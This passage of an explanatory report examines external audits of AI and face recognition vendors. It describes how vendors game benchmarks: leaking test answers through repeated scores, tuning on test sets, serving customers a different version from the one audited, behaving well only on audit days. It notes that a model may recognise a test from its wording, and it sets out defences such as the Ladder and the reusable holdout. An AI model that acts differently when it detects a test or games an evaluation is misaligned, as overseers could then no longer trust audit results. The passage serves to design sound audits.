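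At level 1, which the proposal calls the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Confidence increases up to level 4, where auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

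On this scale, METR's work inside Anthropic had some features of level 2, although it concentrated on one question. A published level would have helped readers see this, but they still would not have known what the redacted evidence contained.

The proposal also tries to make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard terms would keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. A separate body, with standards approved by the government, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Some of the people who wrote the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted it. This is a reason to read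 its recommendations critically, though these organisations also have first-hand knowledge of the weaknesses in current arrangements.

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with what Anthropic calls "independent external auditors or evaluators". According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

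Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors and may need to change little. The commitment could give companies without any their first regular outside examination. But hiring an auditor does not by itself determine how much the auditor can see or publish, and a paid auditor has another reason to please the client. Because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, the first auditors may have to agree with the companies they examine on what counts as a pass.

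## Test designs that are harder to distort

A test's design affects how easily a vendor can raise its score without improving its product. Each design below prevents some kinds of distortion but not others, and each has a drawback.

### Tests that vendors never see

A held-out test is the most direct protection against contamination, because a vendor cannot train on test items it has never had. NIST's face recognition tests work this way, with vendors' software running on NIST's own computers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* that NIST supplies no training images and forbids the software to adapt to the images it processes. The software also may not contact a server, because it could then send the images out. If NIST detects an attempt to contact one, it stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its reports.

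Vendors still know roughly what to expect. NIST tells them, for example, that the people pictured range from a few months old to at least 90, and that it intends to use mugshots in which the eyes are 40 to 300 pixels apart.

The results suggest that much of the industry's progress has been real. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, report that by 2018 at least 30 developers had produced algorithms more accurate than the best one from late 2013. Developers had no access to the test images, so memorising them cannot explain the improvement.

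Vendors mostly submit laboratory prototypes to NIST, not the products they sell. NIST's procedure is also hard to copy for frontier models that run only on the vendor's servers, because the auditor has to send the test prompts to those servers. The test may therefore no longer be secret after its first use.

### What repeated scores give away

A vendor can also learn about a hidden test from its own scores. In a competition with 100 yes-or-no questions, for example, an entrant who changes one answer in its submitted list and resubmits will see the score rise or fall by a point, which reveals the right answer to that question. Repeating this for each question reveals the whole test in about 100 submissions.

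NIST's vendors cannot do this because they submit software and never see the images. But they can keep the changes that raised their score, and some of those will have helped only by luck. NIST accepts one submission per vendor every four months, partly to limit tuning to the test data. At that rate, a vendor could submit 30 versions in ten years. If all 30 were equally good, with a true error rate of 10%, the lowest measured error rate would on average be about 0.6 percentage points too low on a test of 10,000 items, and 0.06 points too low on a test of a million.

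Organisers of online competitions want faster feedback, so researchers have designed rules for which scores to release. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show why such rules are needed with an attack that uses only random guesses. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and makes a final list by answering each question the way most of the kept lists did. With 4,000 scored questions, the expected score of the final list is about 57% after 400 submissions and 64% after 1,600. The list is still right only half the time on questions that did not count towards the score.

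Blum and Hardt's rule, the Ladder, releases a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The table shows an invented example with a step of 2 points, in which the Ladder rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of 2.

| Submission | Actual score | Score needed for an update | Score the entrant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
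| 1 | 70.4 | none | 70 |
| 2 | 71.3 | above 72 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.0 | above 72 | 70 |
| 4 | 72.9 | above 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.8 | above 74 | 72 |
| 6 | 75.2 | above 74 | 76 |

With the Ladder, an entrant cannot tell that submission 2 was slightly better than submission 1 and submission 3 slightly worse, so small lucky changes no longer guide the next attempt. With ordinary scores, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, making it ten times as large after 1,000 submissions as after 10. For the Ladder on 4,000 items, Blum and Hardt's upper limit on the error grows by only about 13% over the same range.

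The Ladder also hides small real improvements. To reduce this, Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the step by a statistical test. If two submissions differ in correctness on a tenth of 4,000 items, the new one must score about half a percentage point higher. They applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the rule does little harm to an honest ranking. The evidence that it resists cheating comes from the simulated attack. An entrant with several accounts can also weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. NIST requires a signed agreement and an email address at a real organisation, which makes it harder to enter under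 several names.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, which compares the score on the developer's own data with the score on the hidden test. If the two are close, it reports the developer's score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden items. If they are far apart, it reports the hidden score with a little random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before it stops answering.

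| Version | Developer's data | Hidden test | Reported | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 90% | 0 |
| B | 94% | 91% | 94% | 0 |
| C | 99% | 89% | 89% | 1 |

The developer learns that version C has overfitted, but the scores reported for A and B are 2 and 3 points too high. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) states that the number of times a test can safely be reused grows roughly with the square of the test's size.

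Dwork and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 training and 10,000 hidden records with random labels, so no classifier could truly be right more than half the time. Without the rule, a classifier built by repeatedly consulting the hidden records appeared to be over 63% accurate. The rule essentially eliminated this false gain, and in a second experiment it still let the developer find real patterns. These experiments used looser settings than the rule's mathematical guarantee requires. But the guarantee does not depend on where the first estimate comes from, so an auditor could apply the rule to a vendor's own claimed score.

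*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tested several rules for releasing scores against a simulated attacker. When the attacker could repeatedly see raw scores from the same hidden test, it succeeded in all 20 runs, inflating its apparent progress by about twice the study's limit for sampling error. The Ladder, rounded scores, a fresh random subset for each query, and a single final score each kept the inflation below that limit.

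Ordinary developers may do much less damage than these attackers. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they chose the best of 30 combinations of training settings, once by its score on separate data and once by its score on the test. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the two methods gave the same combination in nearly half the runs. In 20 of 24 comparisons, choosing by test score inflated results by less, on average, than the normal variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when the team tuned every model on the test.

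Blum and Hardt suggest that this is because developers who only look for clear improvements over their previous best are already behaving as if the Ladder were in force. Score-release rules are therefore most useful when vendors submit many versions or have a strong incentive to exploit small differences. They also matter when only some vendors tune on the test, which Fregonara and colleagues found gives those vendors an unfair advantage.

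### Fresh items

If an auditor writes new test items for each round, vendors gain nothing from having memorised the old ones, and the auditor has less need to limit the scores it releases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, using that round's set only to help develop the next models.

*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) describes a series of face recognition challenges, begun in 2015, whose organisers tried to prevent overfitting by choosing 3,531 people who did not appear in popular collections such as VGG-Face. These people were new to the algorithms at first. But participants ran their own algorithms on images that NIST gave them and sent back the results, so they had the pictures from then on.

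New items can also be harder or easier than the old ones. An auditor can estimate the difference by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If the older model scores 8 points lower on the new items and the vendor's current model scores 10 points lower, most of the current model's drop probably comes from harder items. This check is imperfect because a change in difficulty may affect weak and strong models differently. New items are also expensive, especially photographs taken with consent, and each new set may expose more people's data.

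### Random dates and unannounced tasks

Secret, random test dates make it harder for a vendor to behave well only during audits. If a vendor served customers a worse version on a fifth of all days, an auditor who tested on ten random days would have an 89% chance of testing on at least one of the bad days. In the strategic reporting simulations described earlier, companies that evaded a known schedule were caught under a secret one. But a random date does not help if the model can recognise the test from its wording.

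To detect narrow repair, the auditor can add a neighbouring task without announcing it. NIST's procedure allows for something similar. When NIST acquires a new set of photographs, it runs each vendor's two most recent algorithms on them, so vendors cannot first submit a version tuned to those photographs. In December 2020 it added photographs from registered-traveller kiosks, which revealed a weakness that the mugshot scores had not shown. The best algorithms were missing only about 0.1% of matches in good portraits, but error rates on the kiosk photographs were often above 20%, even for the more accurate algorithms. Many of the kiosk photographs cut off part of the face or showed people looking down, and nobody had taken them with face recognition in mind, so the high error rates don't show that vendors had neglected difficult photographs in order to do well on mugshots.

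The auditor should choose the extra tasks before seeing any results, because someone who tries twenty tasks and publishes the worst can make almost any product look narrowly repaired. One fair method is to publish a list of ten tasks that the vendor advertises and draw three at random. A vendor that had repaired only seven of the ten would have a 29% chance of being tested only on repaired ones. The drawback is that the auditor must prepare good test items for all ten tasks, or be able to do so quickly.

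### Checking the version

Customers learn little from a careful test of a special version of the software. NIST guards against one form of this problem by running each algorithm on a small set of validation images and checking that the outputs match the developer's exactly. If they differ, the developer can correct the software or ask NIST to continue anyway. This check shows that NIST is running the software as the developer intended, but not that customers receive the same software.

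An auditor can check whether customers get the same version that was tested by buying the product through an ordinary customer account and sending it some of the same inputs. Face recognition software should normally give identical outputs at the same settings. A language model may word its answers differently each time, so the auditor has to compare averages over many prompts. If the tested version solves 80% of 500 tasks and the customer version solves 70%, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. With only 50 tasks, the same gap could easily be luck.

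Differences in style can give an earlier warning. For example, comparing average answer lengths would probably have shown that the public release of Llama 4 Maverick was not the version Meta had entered in Chatbot Arena.

These checks cover only the day the auditor makes them, so the auditor has to repeat them after updates. A vendor could also recognise the auditor's account. Buying through several unrelated customers reduces that risk but costs more and may conflict with the vendor's terms.

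### Sampling after release

Even when an audit tests the right version of a system, the system can fail in use because people, inputs and settings change. Raji and Fried contrast facial recognition's near-perfect benchmark scores with eight police trials in London between 2016 and 2018, in which 96% of the software's identifications of suspects were false.

Those two figures measure different things, and accurate software could produce both. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on a watchlist. If the software recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people, it will produce about 100 false alerts, and 92% of its alerts will be wrong. Sampling real alerts would reveal this error rate, which a test with equal numbers of people on and off the watchlist would hide. A police force can also use the sample to see how much work and risk each correct match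 involves.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose making such sampling continuous. The auditor sets a limit, such as a maximum error rate, and repeatedly estimates the risk that the system is breaking it. Suppose the limit is 2% and the auditor checks 400 cases a month. Twelve errors in one month would be a rate of 3%, but a system exactly at the limit would produce at least that many in about 11% of months. If the auditor raised an alarm each time, that system would set off more than one a year on average. Six months at 3% would be much stronger evidence that a system is over the limit.

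The right answers may still come late, or never, as with loan applicants whom a bank refused. Vadlamani and colleagues add that auditors must decide which uses of a product count as reasonable, and that the software they use to select relevant cases can make mistakes. The samples also contain customers' data, so outside auditors usually need the company's cooperation.

### Auditing how a company builds its product

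All of these designs measure what a product does. Raji and colleagues argue in *Saving Face* that auditors should also examine how the company built the product, including its data collection, testing, documentation and safeguards.

Examining engineering records could help distinguish broad from narrow repairs. A vendor that collected more varied photographs and one that adjusted only the last step of its gender classifier could get the same benchmark score, but their records would be quite different. With CelebSET, inspecting the lists of celebrities that products could name revealed an imbalance that the accuracy scores did not show.

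Raji and colleagues cite the tax audits in Australia and Malaysia mentioned earlier as evidence that inspecting a process works. They add that the audited companies felt less intimidated, and that studies of peer review and computer security had similar results.

The tax analogy only loosely supports the idea. The Australian study that Raji and colleagues cite is about procedural justice, which in tax research usually means whether taxpayers feel that the authority treats them fairly, so some of the improvement may come from fairer treatment rather than closer inspection. Tax auditors also have detailed rules and an amount owed to check against. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet developed a comprehensive framework for AI. They suggest starting with standard documents such as datasheets and model cards, which describe the origin and limits of a dataset or model.

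A process audit requires inside access, which makes the auditor dependent on the company. It can also become a check on paperwork, as Power warned about auditing in general. A company with excellent records can still sell a product that fails, so a process audit works best alongside a test of results.

### Telling broad repair from narrow repair

To find out how far a repair spread, an auditor needs to measure at least two tasks before and after the audit, publish the results for one, and keep the other private. The first measurements must come before any private notice to the vendor, because the vendor can start repairs once notified.

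The error rates in this table are invented.

| Company | Audited? | Published task, before | Published task, after | Private task, before | Private task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | 20% | 5% | 24% | 21% |
| Y | Yes | 20% | 5% | 24% | 10% |
| Z | No | 20% | 17% | 24% | 21% |

Company X's error rate fell by 15 percentage points on the published task and by 3 on the private one. The 12-point difference is an estimate of how much more the audit improved performance on the published task than on the private one, assuming both error rates would have fallen by the same amount without the audit. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

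At company Y, error rates fell by 15 points on the published task and 14 on the private one. That could mean that the audit led to a broad repair, or that the whole industry was improving and the audit did nothing. Company Z helps to separate these explanations because nobody audited it, and its error rates fell by 3 points on both tasks. If X and Y would otherwise have improved at the same pace as Z, the audit accounts for 12 points of improvement on the published task at both companies. On the private task, it accounts for 11 points at Y and none at X, so Y's repair was broad and X's was narrow.

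The auditor can partly check the main assumption by measuring both tasks more than once before the audit. If X's errors had already fallen by 4 points more on the published task than on the private task over an equal period before the audit, that trend alone could explain 4 of the 12 points.

The auditor should report changes in error rates as proportions as well as in points, because an easy task has little room to improve. If errors fall from 20% to 5% on one task and from 4% to 1% on another, the drops are 15 points and 3 points, but both error rates have fallen by three quarters. The auditor should also show the change on each task separately, because a 12-point difference between them could come from a 12-point improvement on one task and no change on the other, or from a 6-point improvement on one and a 6-point decline on the other.

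Chance also adds uncertainty. If each of company X's four measurements used a different set of 1,000 items, the margin of error on its 12-point difference would be about 5 points either way. Comparisons between CelebSET's subgroups would be much less precise, because each subgroup has 20 people.

If the Gender Shades auditors had also recorded age estimates in 2017, later researchers could have used this design to study Microsoft's age gap. But keeping such results private raises an ethical problem, because customers go on using a product that the auditor knows is faulty. An auditor could limit the delay to a few months, and should not withhold a result at all when the fault could seriously hurt someone.

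### Secret tests and open tests

Most of these designs require the auditor to keep something secret, which also makes the auditor's own mistakes harder to find. In March 2020, NIST removed images that should not have been in its mugshot tests, including side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. After the correction, every algorithm's measured rate of missed matches fell. The correction also changed a conclusion about the test, because accuracy was now better when the database held one recent photograph of each person than when it held all their past ones.

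NIST found and disclosed the error, but vendors could not have found it themselves because they could not inspect the images. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark is public, so anyone could examine its faulty tests, but developers could also train on the answers.

An auditor can publish information about a test while keeping most of its items secret. Raji and colleagues recommend a datasheet that states which groups a benchmark covers and which products it suits. The auditor can also release a few sample items, let vendors appeal suspicious results, and have a second independent body inspect the full set. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, so that body should be small and have no ties to the vendors.

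The auditor can then publish retired items, if the people in them have agreed. Before the test, the auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the whole set, a short code that changes if anyone alters an item. Once the items are public, anyone can check them for mistakes and use the code to confirm that they are the ones the auditor used. People will find some mistakes only after the scores have influenced buyers, and vendors will be able to train on the old items before the next round.
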